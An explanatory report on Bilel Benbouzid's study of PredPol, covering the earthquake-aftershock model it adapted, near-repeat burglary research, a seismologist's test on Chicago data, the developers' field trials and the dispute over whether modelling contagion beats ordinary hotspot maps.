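# Bilel Benbouzid's "Des crimes et des séismes": predictive policing, earthquake models and divination

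## The study and the software it examines

Predictive policing uses statistical models to estimate where crime will probably happen next, so that patrols can get there first. Its best-known product in the 2010s was PredPol, a Californian program that showed police a map of their city marking the squares, some 200 metres across, where the risk of crime was highest. Its developers had adapted their model from the statistics of earthquake aftershocks. The French sociologist Bilel Benbouzid examined this adaptation in "Des crimes et des séismes" ("Crimes and earthquakes"), a 2017 article in issue 206 of the journal *Réseaux*. Its subtitle translates as "predictive policing at the intersection of science, technology and divination".

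In *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation* (2019), his English article on the same inquiry, Benbouzid asks how a model could predict crimes in a Californian laboratory but stop working in the Alpine town of Chambéry. The seismologist David Marsan, whose method the Californians had borrowed, tested the model there on burglaries in Chicago. Benbouzid answers that Marsan and the Californian developers tested the model differently because they wanted different things from it. Marsan wanted a model that fits the world and helps explain it, and he works in a field where a false alarm can cause the needless evacuation of a city. The developers wanted better scores than rival programs, and their customers lose little when a patrol finds no crime. Benbouzid calls these attitudes moral visions of prediction, where "moral" refers more to what a researcher considers good work than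 to whether the software treats people fairly.

Benbouzid came to the subject through crime prevention. He took an engineering degree and then, in 2011, a doctorate, according to *Dr. Bilel BENBOUZID*, a profile by aivancity, a French school where he is an affiliate professor. His thesis was on situational prevention, which tries to stop crimes by changing the places where they happen rather than the people who commit them. Since 2013 he has taught sociology at the University of Paris-Est Marne-la-Vallée. He also co-directed INNOX, a state-funded project on modelling and simulation as a form of expertise in public policy, according to *Bilel Benbouzid*, a short biography from Books and Ideas.

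The PredPol inquiry was part of that project and ran from June 2013 to March 2017. It produced the *Réseaux* article and *Who Benefits from the Crime?* (2016), a polemical essay whose French original, *À qui profite le crime ?*, came out on 13 September 2016. The first part of a March 2018 seminar paper, *La police prédictive aux Etats-Unis dans la science, l'administration et le droit*, reuses the content of the *Réseaux* article. The English article followed in 2019. This report draws its account of his argument from these companion texts, not from the *Réseaux* article itself.

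### Hotspot maps and near-repeats

A hotspot map shows where recorded crime has been concentrated. The analyst lays a grid over the city, moves a circular window of fixed width across it, and counts the past crimes inside the window at each cell. Smoothing turns these counts into a density, which the map displays as hotspots. Such maps have been the main tool for choosing where to send extra patrols since the early 1990s. The simplest version gives a burglary from last night the same weight as one from last spring.

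Before he wrote about earthquakes, Benbouzid described Ken Pease's research on repeat burglary in *De la prévention situationnelle au predictive policing*, a 2015 article for which he interviewed the sociologist Tim Hope and corresponded at length with Pease, a criminologist. In the mid-1980s the British Home Office gave Pease a project to reduce burglary in Kirkholt, in the north of England. Pease found that most of the burglaries fell on a small number of households, which surprised the police, who had not imagined that a burglar would return to the same address. Pease's team concentrated patrols, security advice and neighbourhood watch on recent victims, and burglaries fell sharply. With Canadian colleagues, he then measured how the risk declined over time. For a month after a burglary, a household was twelve times as likely as usual to be burgled again, and after that the risk dropped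 steeply.

A burglary also puts the neighbours at risk. Criminologists use the term near-repeat victimisation for the pattern in which a crime is often followed soon by another at the same place or close by. Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson, of the Jill Dando Institute of Crime Science in London, studied it with the Knox test, a tool from epidemiology that checks whether events cluster in space and time together more than chance would allow. They found that a burglary raised the risk within about 400 metres for one to two months. The house next door was at most risk during the first week, and houses of identical design in the same row tended to be burgled too. Burglars had given interviewers some of the reasons, saying that they go back for what they could not carry the first time and tell one another which houses are easy. Pease and his colleagues used the 400-metre and two-month limits in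 ProMap, a map that weights past burglaries by how near and how recent they are.

The cause of the repetition is harder to establish, and Pease and his collaborator Graham Farrell offered two explanations. In the first, which they called "flag", a house has a lasting weakness, such as a hidden back door, and each burglary only signals a risk that was already there. In the second, which they called "boost", the first burglary makes the next one more likely because the burglar has learned the way in.

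Unequal vulnerability and contagion produce much the same pattern in burglary figures. If burglaries struck every household independently and with the same probability, the number per household would follow the Poisson distribution, the standard law for rare events. Surveys show more households with several burglaries than that law allows. A broader formula, the negative binomial distribution, fits much better, but it fits equally well whether houses differ in vulnerability or one burglary makes another more likely. The fading of risk after the first month does not distinguish the two explanations either. Burglars will tend to return soonest to the easy houses, so a mixture of easy and hard targets can look like contagion that wears off. In 1996 a group of statisticians and criminologists that included Pease and Hope jointly modelled the step from non-victim to victim and the step from victim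 to repeat victim. They found no factor that set repeat victims apart from victims in general.

Pease took the results as good enough support for boost, and so for protecting recent victims quickly. Hope, working with the econometrician Alan Trickett, focused on the fact that most people suffer no crime and most victims do not become victims again. They ran the 1996 model for three imaginary levels of initial risk. After a first victimisation, a risk of 0.005 rose to 0.22, a risk of 0.4 stayed the same, and a risk of 1 fell to 0.6. The last case is a thought experiment, as no real household is certain to be burgled, but Hope drew from this the idea that people drift towards immunity rather than ever greater danger. He explained the immunity by money and social ties. Better-off residents buy alarms and organise watch schemes, and security becomes a "club" good, which only members share.

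In 2015 Benbouzid treated both men's interpretations as consistent with the same statistics, and wrote that nobody had yet separated flag from boost. The distinction matters for PredPol because its model adds a term for the lasting risk of a place to a term for the risk that each crime spreads around it. If most repetition is flag, the second term contributes little to the forecast, and an ordinary hotspot map already contains most of the useful information.

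The 2016 essay also returns to Hope's concern with unequal protection. PredPol learned mainly from crimes that victims had reported, and some groups report much less than others because they expect nothing from the police. Benbouzid feared that the software would steer patrols away from these groups. He thought this exclusion was more serious than the police discrimination that most critics had in mind.

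### A start-up and its slogan

PredPol began in Santa Cruz. In 2010 two entrepreneurs, Caleb Baskin and Ryan Coonerty, approached the mathematician George Mohler and the archaeologist Jeffrey Brantingham about turning their publicly funded research into a business. A few private investors put in $1.3 million in 2012, and a second round raised $2.4 million in 2014. Mohler and Brantingham both held shares, so the people best placed to measure whether the software worked also had an interest in selling it, an objection the journalist Darwin Bond Graham raised early on.

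The company aimed its sales at police chiefs and bypassed their departments' crime analysts, who already had mapping software. It offered a simple dashboard that ran on outside servers, so departments did not have to pay to maintain their own. Its slogan, "More Than a Hotspot Tool", was justified by the model's second term, which represented contagion. A crime was supposed to set off further crimes nearby, as an earthquake sets off aftershocks.

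Criminologists had been working on repeat victimisation since the 1980s, so PredPol did not need seismology to explain the idea. Benbouzid argues that earthquakes made better publicity because they suggested that real science had at last arrived in police work and had found the mathematics of crime. He calls the comparison with earthquakes the company's "founding myth". The phrase is a little unfair to the mathematicians, who took their statistical method from seismology and cited Marsan's work when they published. In 2019 Benbouzid himself describes the method as a transposition of Marsan's, adapted for police use.

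Benbouzid's strongest evidence about the marketing is PredPol's contract with the police of Modesto, California, described in a confidential document that Bond Graham leaked. During its launch phase, the company sold the software at a 60% discount, and in return the police agreed to promote it. That would explain why the press kept finding police chiefs who were delighted with PredPol. The deal makes their praise nearly worthless as evidence that the software worked, but it doesn't show how many departments bought the software because of that praise. In Oakland, activists wrote an open letter asking the city council for a public debate and independent research before it accepted a similar offer.

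The company changed its name to Geolitica on 4 March 2021 because "predictive policing" had come to include practices such as facial recognition, according to its announcement in Santa Cruz Tech Beat's *Geolitica* (2021). In the autumn of 2023 the company was preparing to close at the end of the year, and SoundThinking, another police-technology firm, had hired its engineers, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023).

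### Asking the seismologist

PredPol kept its source code secret, so outsiders had few ways to examine the software. One was to compare its scores with those of other algorithms. In *Étude critique d'un système d'analyse prédictive appliqué à la criminalité*, Benslimane (2014) ran simulations to check a paper by Mohler on homicide and gun crime in Chicago, and judged the paper's results unconvincing. According to Benbouzid's summary of that work, standard algorithms scored fairly close to PredPol's. Such a comparison can show that a product barely outperforms its competitors, but it reveals little about how the product works.

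Benbouzid instead consulted Marsan, the source of the borrowed method. In 2008 Marsan and his colleague Olivier Lengliné had published a paper in *Science* on how earthquakes of all sizes trigger others in cascades, and PredPol's mathematicians cited it. Benbouzid asked Marsan to explain the method and then to run it on Chicago's open crime data, which PredPol's mathematicians had also used. They probably studied different crimes, since Marsan worked on burglaries and the Chicago paper that Benslimane checked dealt with homicide and guns. After running the method, Marsan doubted that the model could do better than an ordinary hotspot map. He sent his note to Mohler in September 2015, and Mohler replied with a defence.

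Benbouzid, a sociologist, had set out to understand a piece of software and ended up starting a scientific dispute about it. He says he had not expected this, but he made it his method, because when two specialists disagree over the same model, each has to spell out assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. This was also a change of role, since in 2015 he had written that a sociologist of science should keep predictive policing open to discussion without entering the argument about whether it works. A year later, he published Marsan's doubts to draw a response from the company.

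The study also has much more material from Marsan than from Mohler about their dispute. Marsan speaks in several long interviews, where he also speculates about Mohler's motives, while Mohler's side comes from one email and his published papers. This imbalance partly explains the contrast between the careful seismologist and the hurried developer.

Benbouzid drew the theory behind his method from Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science. Latour held that every technical object, from a door hinge to an algorithm, is opaque, because nobody can understand it without also considering the people, choices, purposes and repairs that made it exist and keep it going. One learns about these by handling the object. Benbouzid compares himself to an archaeologist who examines an unfamiliar object from several sides and tries to reproduce it, though he relied on Marsan for the hands-on work. He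 concludes that waiting for PredPol to become transparent is useless.

This goes too far. Secrecy is a different obstacle from the opacity Latour describes, and publishing the code would have removed it. Marsan ran a program closely related to PredPol's, not PredPol's own. With the code, he or Benslimane could have tested the product that police were paying for, and in 2016 Benbouzid himself complained that the company would not discuss how well the product worked. The code alone, however, would not have revealed why Mohler preferred one remedy to another when the data changed from year to year, a choice Marsan did bring out by reading the model.

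The other theoretical quarrel is with Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns, who had written on "algorithmic governmentality" in *Réseaux* in 2013. On their account, a law is an explicit statement that people can obey or break, and they can argue their case before a judge. Machine learning derives its norms from records of what people already do, so its results look like plain reality, and there is nobody to argue against. Any injustice in the output then seems to come from society rather than the calculation, so people may still protest at the effects but lose the ability to criticise the calculation itself.

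Benbouzid objects that Rouvroy and Berns's theory leaves everybody powerless, including sociologists, since a sociology of controversies needs people who are able to disagree. As it stands, this objection shows only that the theory has discouraging consequences, which does not make it false. The dispute he provoked is a better reply, because two researchers argued over the form of the calculation as well as its effects. But both were experts in this kind of model, and a seismologist's ability to find fault with it does not prove that someone living inside one of PredPol's squares could do the same. The Oakland activists come closer to answering Rouvroy and Berns. They did not have the code either, but they challenged the company's evidence before their city had signed anything.

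## The aftershock model and the developers' evidence for it

Seismologists have a problem much like that of telling "flag" from "boost". Some earthquakes come from the slow build-up of stress on a fault, independently of recent ones, while others are aftershocks, and instruments record both in the same way. To estimate how often a region produces independent earthquakes, seismologists must first remove the aftershocks from the record, a step called declustering.

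The classical methods use fixed rules to link earthquakes. One of them, with typical settings, links a new earthquake to a single earlier one only if it follows within a day, and to an existing cluster only if it follows within five days. Later statisticians replaced the yes-or-no link with a probability, but still had to choose in advance a formula for how an earthquake's influence fades with time and distance.

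Marsan and Lengliné did not use that formula in *Extending Earthquakes' Reach Through Cascading* (2008). They assumed only that the effects of separate earthquakes add up, and that earthquakes of the same magnitude have the same effect on average. Marsan told Benbouzid that he mainly wanted to show that a model with very few assumptions could arrive at the laws that seismologists normally build into their models. One established theory of friction on faults contradicts the assumption that effects add up, and Marsan and Lengliné concede that there is no simple way to measure from the data how far it fails. They kept it because the alternative would have tied the method to a particular physical model again.

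### The equation

The model gives the risk at a place (x, y) and a time t as a sum of two parts:

λ(x, y, t) = μ(x, y) + Σ g(x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ, t − tᵢ, Mᵢ)

The left-hand side, λ, is the expected number of events per unit of area and time, given everything that has happened so far. The first term on the right, μ, is the background rate, the risk at a place regardless of recent events there. The sum runs over all earlier events. Event i happened at (xᵢ, yᵢ) at time tᵢ, with magnitude Mᵢ, and the function g, called the contagion kernel, gives the extra risk that it still contributes at the place and time being considered. This extra risk shrinks with time and distance from the event.

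Statisticians call a model of this kind a self-exciting point process, because each event temporarily raises the chance of more. The earthquake version is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model. It is called "epidemic" because aftershocks trigger their own aftershocks, just as infected people can infect others.

Because burglaries have no magnitude, Mohler, Short and colleagues dropped Mᵢ from the equation when they adapted the model in *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011), so every burglary raises the risk around it by the same amount. This is a considerable loss of information compared with seismology. By Marsan and Lengliné's main estimate, an earthquake of magnitude 7 directly triggers about 250 times as many others as one of magnitude 3. Mohler and his colleagues also multiplied the background rate by a factor that varies over time but is the same across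 the whole city. D'Orsogna and Perc explain in *Statistical physics of crime* (2014) that this factor covers influences such as weather, season and time of day.

### Working out which event triggered which

Nobody observes which events triggered which. A researcher who knew these links could get μ by counting the untriggered events, and g by measuring the gaps between each event and its trigger. Conversely, a researcher who knew μ and g could calculate how probable each link was. Since neither is known, the expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between the two calculations.

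Marsan and Lengliné begin by assuming that each earthquake is equally likely to come from the background or from any earlier earthquake. The fourth earthquake thus gets a weight of one quarter for the background and one quarter for each of its three predecessors. The program then adds up the background weights to estimate μ, and sorts the weighted pairs of earthquakes by distance, delay and magnitude to estimate g. It uses these estimates to recalculate the weights. If the background contributes 0.06 to the risk at the time and place of an earthquake, and one earlier earthquake contributes 0.02, the later earthquake counts as three-quarters background and one-quarter triggered. The program repeats the estimation and the reweighting until the numbers stop changing.

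The procedure works when its assumptions hold. Marsan and Lengliné simulated forty earthquake records with a background rate of 0.25 and recovered 0.248 on average. They then applied the procedure to 6,190 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more in southern California between 1984 and 2002. Background earthquakes made up 19.5% of the total, and other earthquakes had triggered the rest. Direct triggering lasted 10 to 15 days on average, and long aftershock sequences came mostly from chains in which small earthquakes set off further ones.

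The 19.5% background share depends on which earthquakes are included. When Marsan and Lengliné kept only those of magnitude 5 or more, the share rose to 68%, because an aftershock looks independent when the small earthquake that triggered it is missing. Unreported burglaries should have a similar effect on crime data, making contagion look weaker than it is.

### What the method found in burglaries

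Mohler and his colleagues fitted their version to 5,376 burglaries that the Los Angeles police had recorded in 2004 and 2005, in a square of the San Fernando Valley 18 kilometres across. To save computing time, their program assigned each burglary a single origin in each round, drawn at random according to the current probabilities, and then smoothed the resulting points into new estimates. After 75 rounds, it classed 706 burglaries, or 13.1%, as triggered. About 63% of these were at the same house as the burglary that triggered them.

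The model attributed most earthquakes to contagion, but about one burglary in eight. When Marsan later ran it on Chicago burglaries, the contribution of contagion was only 1.7%. The mathematics fits both subjects, but contagion, which made the comparison with earthquakes attractive, matters much less for burglary.

In the estimated kernel, the extra risk peaks within a day or two, which Mohler and his colleagues attribute to burglars working through several neighbouring houses in one spree. A small bump follows at seven days, perhaps because burglars or their victims keep weekly routines. After seven to ten days the risk drops to an intermediate level and stays there for several hundred days. Sprees and routines are plausible cases of one burglary leading to another. The long plateau is harder to explain as contagion, since a house that burglars still favour a year later may simply be an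 easy target.

Mohler and colleagues present the method's automatic separation of lasting risk from contagion as an advantage, but it works only if the model is correct. The background rate is a smooth surface, so it cannot represent one house with a hidden back door on an otherwise safe street, and the model will tend to attribute repeated burglaries there to contagion. The same will tend to happen when one neighbourhood becomes riskier for a few months, because the background can change over time only for the whole area at once. In *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, Reinhart and Greenhouse (2017) showed that the effects of place and of earlier crimes are generally confounded, and that an analysis has to include both. Pease's "flag" and "boost" are therefore still partly mixed in the 13.1%.

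### The 2011 forecasting test

The 2011 paper also tested the model as a forecasting tool. For every day of 2005, the program divided the area into cells of 200 by 200 metres, ranked them by risk using the data up to that day, and flagged the highest-ranked ones. The researchers then counted how many of the next day's burglaries fell in flagged cells.

The developers compared their self-exciting model with the prospective map, a near-repeat map that Pease had created with Bowers and Johnson. On this map, a week-old burglary counts half as much as a new one in the same place. When each method flagged 10% of the cells, the self-exciting model's cells contained 660 of the 2,627 burglaries (25%) and the prospective map's contained 547 (21%).

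This is an improvement of about a fifth, but Mohler and his colleagues attribute it to the background rate, which the prospective map lacks. That map leaves out crimes more than two months old, so it misses places that have regular burglaries but have been quiet lately. An ordinary hotspot map based on a year or two of data would include them. The test therefore shows that adding older crimes improves a map of recent ones. PredPol's selling point was that modelling contagion improves on an ordinary hotspot map, which the test does not show.

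A second comparison in the same paper supports the same conclusion. The researchers searched for the settings with which each method would have captured the most burglaries. The best prospective map used burglaries from the previous 39 weeks instead of eight, so the near-repeat map did best when it was more like an ordinary one. The self-exciting model still captured more burglaries at every share of cells flagged, though its lead was smaller than before at some shares.

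Ten per cent of the area, or about 810 cells a day, is also far more than police can patrol. The later field trials gave officers twenty squares per shift. When fewer cells were flagged, the prospective map with its original settings performed closer to the self-exciting model, so the headline comparison probably overstates the self-exciting model's practical advantage.

### The simpler model that police used

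The program that went to the police used a much simpler formula than the one from 2011. Mohler, Short and colleagues used this formula in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015). In their mathematical survey *Predictive Policing* (2024), Johnson, McKenzie and Wong identify it as the basis of PredPol's patent.

| | Model of 2011 | Grid-cell model of the trials |
|---|---|---|
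| Place | Any point on the map | Squares of 150 by 150 metres |
| Background rate | Smooth surface, with a time factor for the whole area | One constant per square, from the last 365 days |
| Contagion kernel | Shape comes from the data; spreads to nearby streets | Exponential decay over time; stays within the square |

The risk in one cell is

μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where the sum covers the earlier crimes in that cell. The number θ is the branching ratio, the average number of further crimes that one crime directly triggers. The number ω sets how fast the extra risk fades, with an average delay of 1/ω between a crime and the ones it triggers. Both are the same for the whole city, while μ differs from cell to cell.

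Take a cell with a background rate of 0.05 burglaries a day, and let θ be 0.2 and ω be 0.1 per day. These values are illustrative. Each burglary then adds θω = 0.02 to the daily rate at first, and half of this is gone after a week. If burglaries happened 2 and 10 days ago, the present rate is

0.05 + 0.02·exp(−0.2) + 0.02·exp(−1) = 0.05 + 0.0164 + 0.0074 ≈ 0.074 a day.

The two burglaries have raised the risk by almost half, and the chance of at least one burglary in the next 24 hours is about 7%. Even in this cell, which has more than 18 burglaries a year, an officer will usually find no burglary.

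The example also shows how the two terms together determine which cells appear on the map. An average 200-metre cell in the 2011 data had about one burglary every three years, or roughly 0.001 a day. A burglary there immediately raises the rate to 0.021, about twenty times its usual level, but this is still less than half the bad cell's rate after months without a burglary. Since the software shows only the highest-ranking cells, a new burglary mostly changes the order of cells that already have a high background rate.

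The simplified grid-cell model fixes the shape of the kernel in advance, whereas Marsan's contribution to seismology was to let the data determine it. The model keeps the general structure of his method, the iterative estimation and a way of estimating the background rate. The simplification also removed contagion between neighbouring cells, at least in the formula of the 2015 paper. A burglary in one cell adds nothing to the estimated risk in the next, even for a house that shares a wall with the burgled one. The term meant to represent near-repeats therefore covers only repeats within the same cell.

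PredPol's patent *Event forecasting system* (2017) describes the same kind of model and adds some practical rules. The program can ignore links between crimes in the same cell less than an hour apart, since police cannot react that fast and such pairs would distort the estimate of ω. It can also leave out certain links between repeat crimes at one address, which cause problems when fitting the model. The patent allows for other algorithms, so it does not show exactly what ran in each city. But critics could find the basic formula in the patent, even though the source code remained secret.

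### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

The 2015 paper reports the developers' strongest evidence, because it compared the software with working crime analysts. The Los Angeles trials ran in three police divisions, Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest, between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day an analyst and the program separately predicted which squares were most at risk, usually marking twenty for each twelve-hour shift. Officers then received one of the two maps, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. In Kent, England, the researchers compared the two sets of predictions on 58 days in early 2013 without sending either to patrols.

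To measure accuracy fairly, the researchers used maps that no patrol had acted on, since a patrol may prevent the very crime that the map predicted. The program did better in all three places:

| Division | Crimes inside the program's squares | Crimes inside the analyst's squares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% (60 of 615) | 6.8% (42 of 615) | 1.4 |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% (39 of 576) | 4.0% (23 of 576) | 1.7 |
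| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% (46 of 986) | 2.1% (20 of 933) | 2.2 |

On this evidence, the program forecast crime better than the analysts did. The counts are small, but the direction is consistent, and the squares covered only about 0.1% of the land in the Kent divisions and 1.3% in Southwest. The program also did in seconds what took the Los Angeles analysts up to two hours a day and the Kent analyst three to four.

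These results do not establish whether contagion contributed to the program's advantage over the analysts. The Los Angeles analysts worked mainly from maps of the past seven days, and the Kent analyst from information about known offenders, while the program had a full year of crimes. The researchers later scored simple maps of the last seven days' crimes, which did about as well as the analysts and worse than the program. They did not score a map of the last 365 days, which is what remains of the program when its contagion term is removed. They note that Mohler had made such a comparison for homicides, but Benslimane found the results of that work unconvincing.

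The program's squares changed little from day to day, which suggests that its predictions depended mostly on the background rate. In Southwest, 97% of the program's squares on a given day were still there the next day and 62% were there a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. PredPol's *Event forecasting system*, a later patent in the same family, criticises police who target only persistent hotspots, because this approach is "largely static" and misses short-lived ones. But the program's map was far more static than the analyst's, and this may well be why it was more accurate.

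The trials' best-known result is a 7.4% reduction in crime. It comes from a regression that related the number of crimes in a division each day to the minutes officers spent inside the marked squares. On days with the program's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average amount of patrol, that is 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, out of about 58. The researchers projected that this reduction would save Los Angeles about $17 million a year. On days with the analyst's map, the estimated effect was about half as large and not statistically significant.

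The 7.4% comes from comparing patrols in the program's squares with no patrols in marked squares at all. The gain from replacing the analyst with the software is smaller and much less certain. Johnson and colleagues put the analyst's figure at 3.5%, or 2.0 fewer crimes a week, and the standard errors in the paper imply that chance alone could easily produce a gap this large between the two percentages.

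The regression also has a problem, because the researchers randomised the maps but not the patrol time. Officers went to the squares when they had time to spare, and on a day with many crimes they have more calls to answer and less time to patrol them. Days with more patrol would then have fewer crimes even if the patrols deterred nobody.

Comparing the two kinds of day directly avoids this problem, because they were assigned at random, which is the strongest feature of the design. In Foothill, the police recorded 346 crimes on the 62 days with the program's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9. The comparison gives no clear sign that the program's maps reduced crime more than the analysts' did, though a benefit of two crimes a week would be hard to detect in so short a trial.

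Mohler and colleagues disclose their interests on the paper's first page. Five of the seven authors, including Mohler and Brantingham, held stock in PredPol, and the other two worked for the police forces that took part. This is no reason to disbelieve the counts, some of which are awkward for the company, but the missing comparison with a long-term hotspot map would be better done by someone else.

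## The seismologist's test on Chicago burglaries

Marsan knew nothing about crime when he agreed to run his method on Chicago's open data. He spent a week on it, according to Benbouzid's 2016 essay, though he later recalled spending two to three weeks. He studied burglaries from 2014 and 2015. A footnote in Benbouzid's French text dates the working notes to April 2015, so his data could have covered only the first few months of that year.

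### A contagion of 1.7%

In the best of Marsan's models, triggering accounted for 1.7% of burglaries. He wrote that his results "cast strong doubts" on whether such models could outperform simple hotspot maps "obtained by smoothing, for the dataset analyzed". Benbouzid quotes this original English in the 2016 essay, but the French translation and the 2019 article both leave out the reference to the dataset, so Marsan's doubt about one set of burglaries reads like a doubt about the method in general.

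The grid-cell formula that PredPol's developers used in their field trials shows how little 1.7% changes on a map. Take the same cell as before, with a background rate of 0.05 burglaries a day, burglaries 2 and 10 days ago, and ω at 0.1 per day, but lower the branching ratio θ from 0.2 to 0.017. Each burglary now adds only 0.0017 to the daily rate at first, and the present rate is

0.05 + 0.0017·exp(−0.2) + 0.0017·exp(−1) ≈ 0.052 a day.

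The two burglaries raised the risk by almost half with the higher branching ratio, but they raise it by only 4% with the lower one. An increase that small can move one cell above another on the list only if their background rates were nearly equal. The officer's screen therefore shows almost exactly the same squares as a map of the background rate, which is a hotspot map.

If the model is right, adding contagion to a map of the background rate can raise the share of burglaries inside the marked squares by at most 1.7 percentage points. To get all of that, the police would have to mark every place where a triggered burglary might follow, and with twenty squares a shift the gain would be far smaller. A small gain could still matter, because the shares themselves are low. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the program's squares contained 4.7% of crimes, so half a point more would be an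 improvement of about a tenth. Marsan's figure makes a large advantage over hotspot maps very unlikely, but only a direct comparison of forecasts could rule out a small one.

### Two years that did not match

Marsan gave more weight to the finding that burglaries in 2015 did not follow the same pattern in space and time as those in 2014. Statisticians call this non-stationarity. The process that produces the events changes, so a model that fits one year may fail in the next.

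Marsan showed Benbouzid the problem with two simple graphs, one for earthquakes and one for burglaries. Each plots the average distance on the ground between events that are n places apart in a chronological list. For earthquakes, this distance grows steadily with n, because the events that immediately follow an earthquake tend to be its aftershocks. For burglaries, Marsan found no clear trend, and he took this as a sign that the process has very little memory.

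The graph is not very sensitive in a big city, though. *Massively Parallel Exact Inference for Hawkes Processes* (2026), a paper on fast computation for self-exciting models, counts 414,073 Chicago burglaries between 2001 and November 2025, or about 45 a day. The next burglary on the list will usually be in a distant part of the city, whether or not one burglary makes others on the same street more likely. A flat curve therefore rules out contagion on the scale of earthquakes, but a modest amount could easily go undetected.

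The same graph showed a different average distance for each year, so burglaries had become either more scattered across the city or more concentrated. Marsan was comparing a full year with the start of another, so some of the change could be seasonal unless he limited the comparison to the same months.

Non-stationarity is also an awkward argument for hotspot maps, because a map of last year's burglaries goes out of date for the same reason. If the dangerous streets change over the year, the best map gives recent burglaries more weight, and PredPol's second term does this even if no burglary ever causes another. Marsan's small contagion figure thus supports the plain map, but his finding about the two years supports a method that adapts faster. He may be right that past burglaries in Chicago are a poor guide to future ones, but that would be a problem for every method that relies on them.

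Marsan added that burglars may react when police patrol according to a forecast, and later burglaries will then no longer fit the pattern behind the forecast. Seismologists do not have this problem. In his original wording, this applies to places where police already use such algorithms. The translation in Benbouzid's 2019 article presents it as a possible cause of the change in Chicago, but Marsan's conclusion gives no evidence for that.

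### Mohler's reply

Mohler answered on 3 September 2015, in a friendly email that Benbouzid quotes at length. He had seen branching ratios from 0 to 0.5, depending on the city and the type of crime, so Marsan's 1.7% was within that range. He also agreed that a simpler model might do better under cross-validation, which means fitting a model to one part of the data and testing it on another.

This is a large concession. If the branching ratio is 0.5, half of all crimes follow from earlier ones, and contagion is well worth modelling. If it is 0, the program does no more than a hotspot map, though police pay a subscription for it. A police chief considering "More Than a Hotspot Tool" would have wanted to know which ratio applied to his city.

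Mohler's main technical objection was that Marsan's model seemed to have more than 30 parameters and might be overfitting, meaning that it fitted chance patterns in the data that would not recur. He suggested penalising complexity more heavily or fixing part of the model's shape in advance. Overfitting could certainly have made Marsan's forecasts worse, but it is a less convincing explanation for the 1.7% figure, because a contagion kernel with too much freedom will usually fit chance clusters as contagion, which raises the figure. The figure could be too low if the excess freedom was in the background rate, because a very detailed background map can account for repeat burglaries that were really triggered by earlier ones.

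Mohler also pointed out that Marsan's exponential smoothing of past events was essentially a self-exciting model without a background rate. This is a good point, and it makes the dispute less clear-cut. Any map on which old burglaries gradually fade is calculated in much the same way as PredPol's second term, whether or not its maker believes in contagion. If PredPol only predicts as well as such a map, that shows the product is not special, but not that burglaries are independent of one another.

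Mohler replied to the point about non-stationarity that the 2011 model already let the background rate vary over time. He called separating contagion from outside fluctuations "a somewhat open problem" and said that modellers often add seasons and other outside influences. But the 2011 model applies the same time factor to the whole area, so it can follow a rise or fall in burglary across Chicago but not a shift from one neighbourhood to another. Marsan had found a change in space as well as time. The simpler formula that Mohler and colleagues used in their field trials has no time factor, and its background rate changes only as old crimes drop out of the 365-day window.

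Marsan was critical of this remedy and said the developers were "driving blind". He told Benbouzid that when a model works one year and not the next, a statistician makes it more flexible, whereas he would rather ask the Chicago police what had changed. Perhaps they had started counting burglaries differently, or officers had changed their habits. The contagion might even have differed from year to year, in which case the time factor belonged in the kernel, which is much harder to adjust.

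The question about counting shows that this disagreement has practical consequences. Suppose recorded burglaries in a district fall by a fifth. A time factor will fit the fall equally well whether burglars have moved away or officers have begun to file some break-ins under another heading. Patrols should move in the first case and stay in the second, but no one can tell from the burglary records alone which has happened. Marsan's criticism of Mohler personally is weaker. He inferred from Mohler's "attitude" that Mohler was not trying to understand the changes, but allowed that he might be. Benbouzid also does not report that Marsan ever put his questions to the Chicago police.

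### Accuracy and precision

Benbouzid explains the disagreement with a distinction from Lorraine Daston, a historian of science. She defines accuracy as the fit of numbers to some part of the world, and precision as the clarity and distinctness of the results, which can be perfectly precise without matching anything. In Benbouzid's view, Marsan tests for accuracy, because he wants a kernel that describes something true about how one event leads to another, while the developers test for precision. The same method could therefore pass the developers' test in California and fail Marsan's in Chambéry. The developers judge algorithms by a hit curve, which plots the share of crimes captured against the number of cells flagged, and the algorithm with the highest curve wins. Benbouzid points out in his 2018 seminar paper that Marsan's note contains no such curve.

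The two tests do differ, but the labels do not suit them. A hit curve compares forecasts with crimes that happened afterwards, so it measures a fit to the world. If PredPol's squares had been merely precise, they would have been sharply drawn but empty of crime, and this would have shown in the curve. Marsan's own distinction between research that tries to understand a process and research that tries to predict it is better, because a model can do one without the other. A model that treats burglaries as contagious when the real cause is a weak back door may still send the patrol to the right street.

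"Fail" is also too strong a word for the Chambéry result. A model that forecasts about as well as a hotspot map does not live up to the company's slogan, but its forecasts are not wrong. Marsan also drew no hit curve, so he and the developers never scored the same burglaries by the same test.

### A direct comparison, on other crimes

Benslimane had already made the comparison missing from Marsan's note, but for homicide and gun crime. He did so in June 2014 at CORTECS, a university group in Grenoble that promotes critical thinking in science. PredPol and the Kent police had given him nothing he could use, so he rebuilt the test from a paper that Mohler published that year. He downloaded the same Chicago records for 2007 to 2012 and got 78,887 crimes, compared with Mohler's 78,852. He then divided the city into a grid of 150-metre cells and ranked them by their number of past crimes. His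 best method only updated the counts every day and flagged the highest-ranked cells.

Benslimane scored each method by the area under its hit curve, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When he flagged between 250 and 500 cells a day, the range Mohler recommended for Chicago, the simple ranking scored 0.559. Mohler's self-exciting model scored 0.557, which Benslimane had to read off the published graph. He estimated the uncertainty at 0.01, so the two were level. But that uncertainty is about a sixth of either method's advantage over chance, so the test could miss a 10% improvement in that advantage.

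PredPol advertised that it could predict half of the crimes by marking 10.3% of the city. He also noted that crime in Chicago is so concentrated that simply counting past crimes by location would achieve much of this result.

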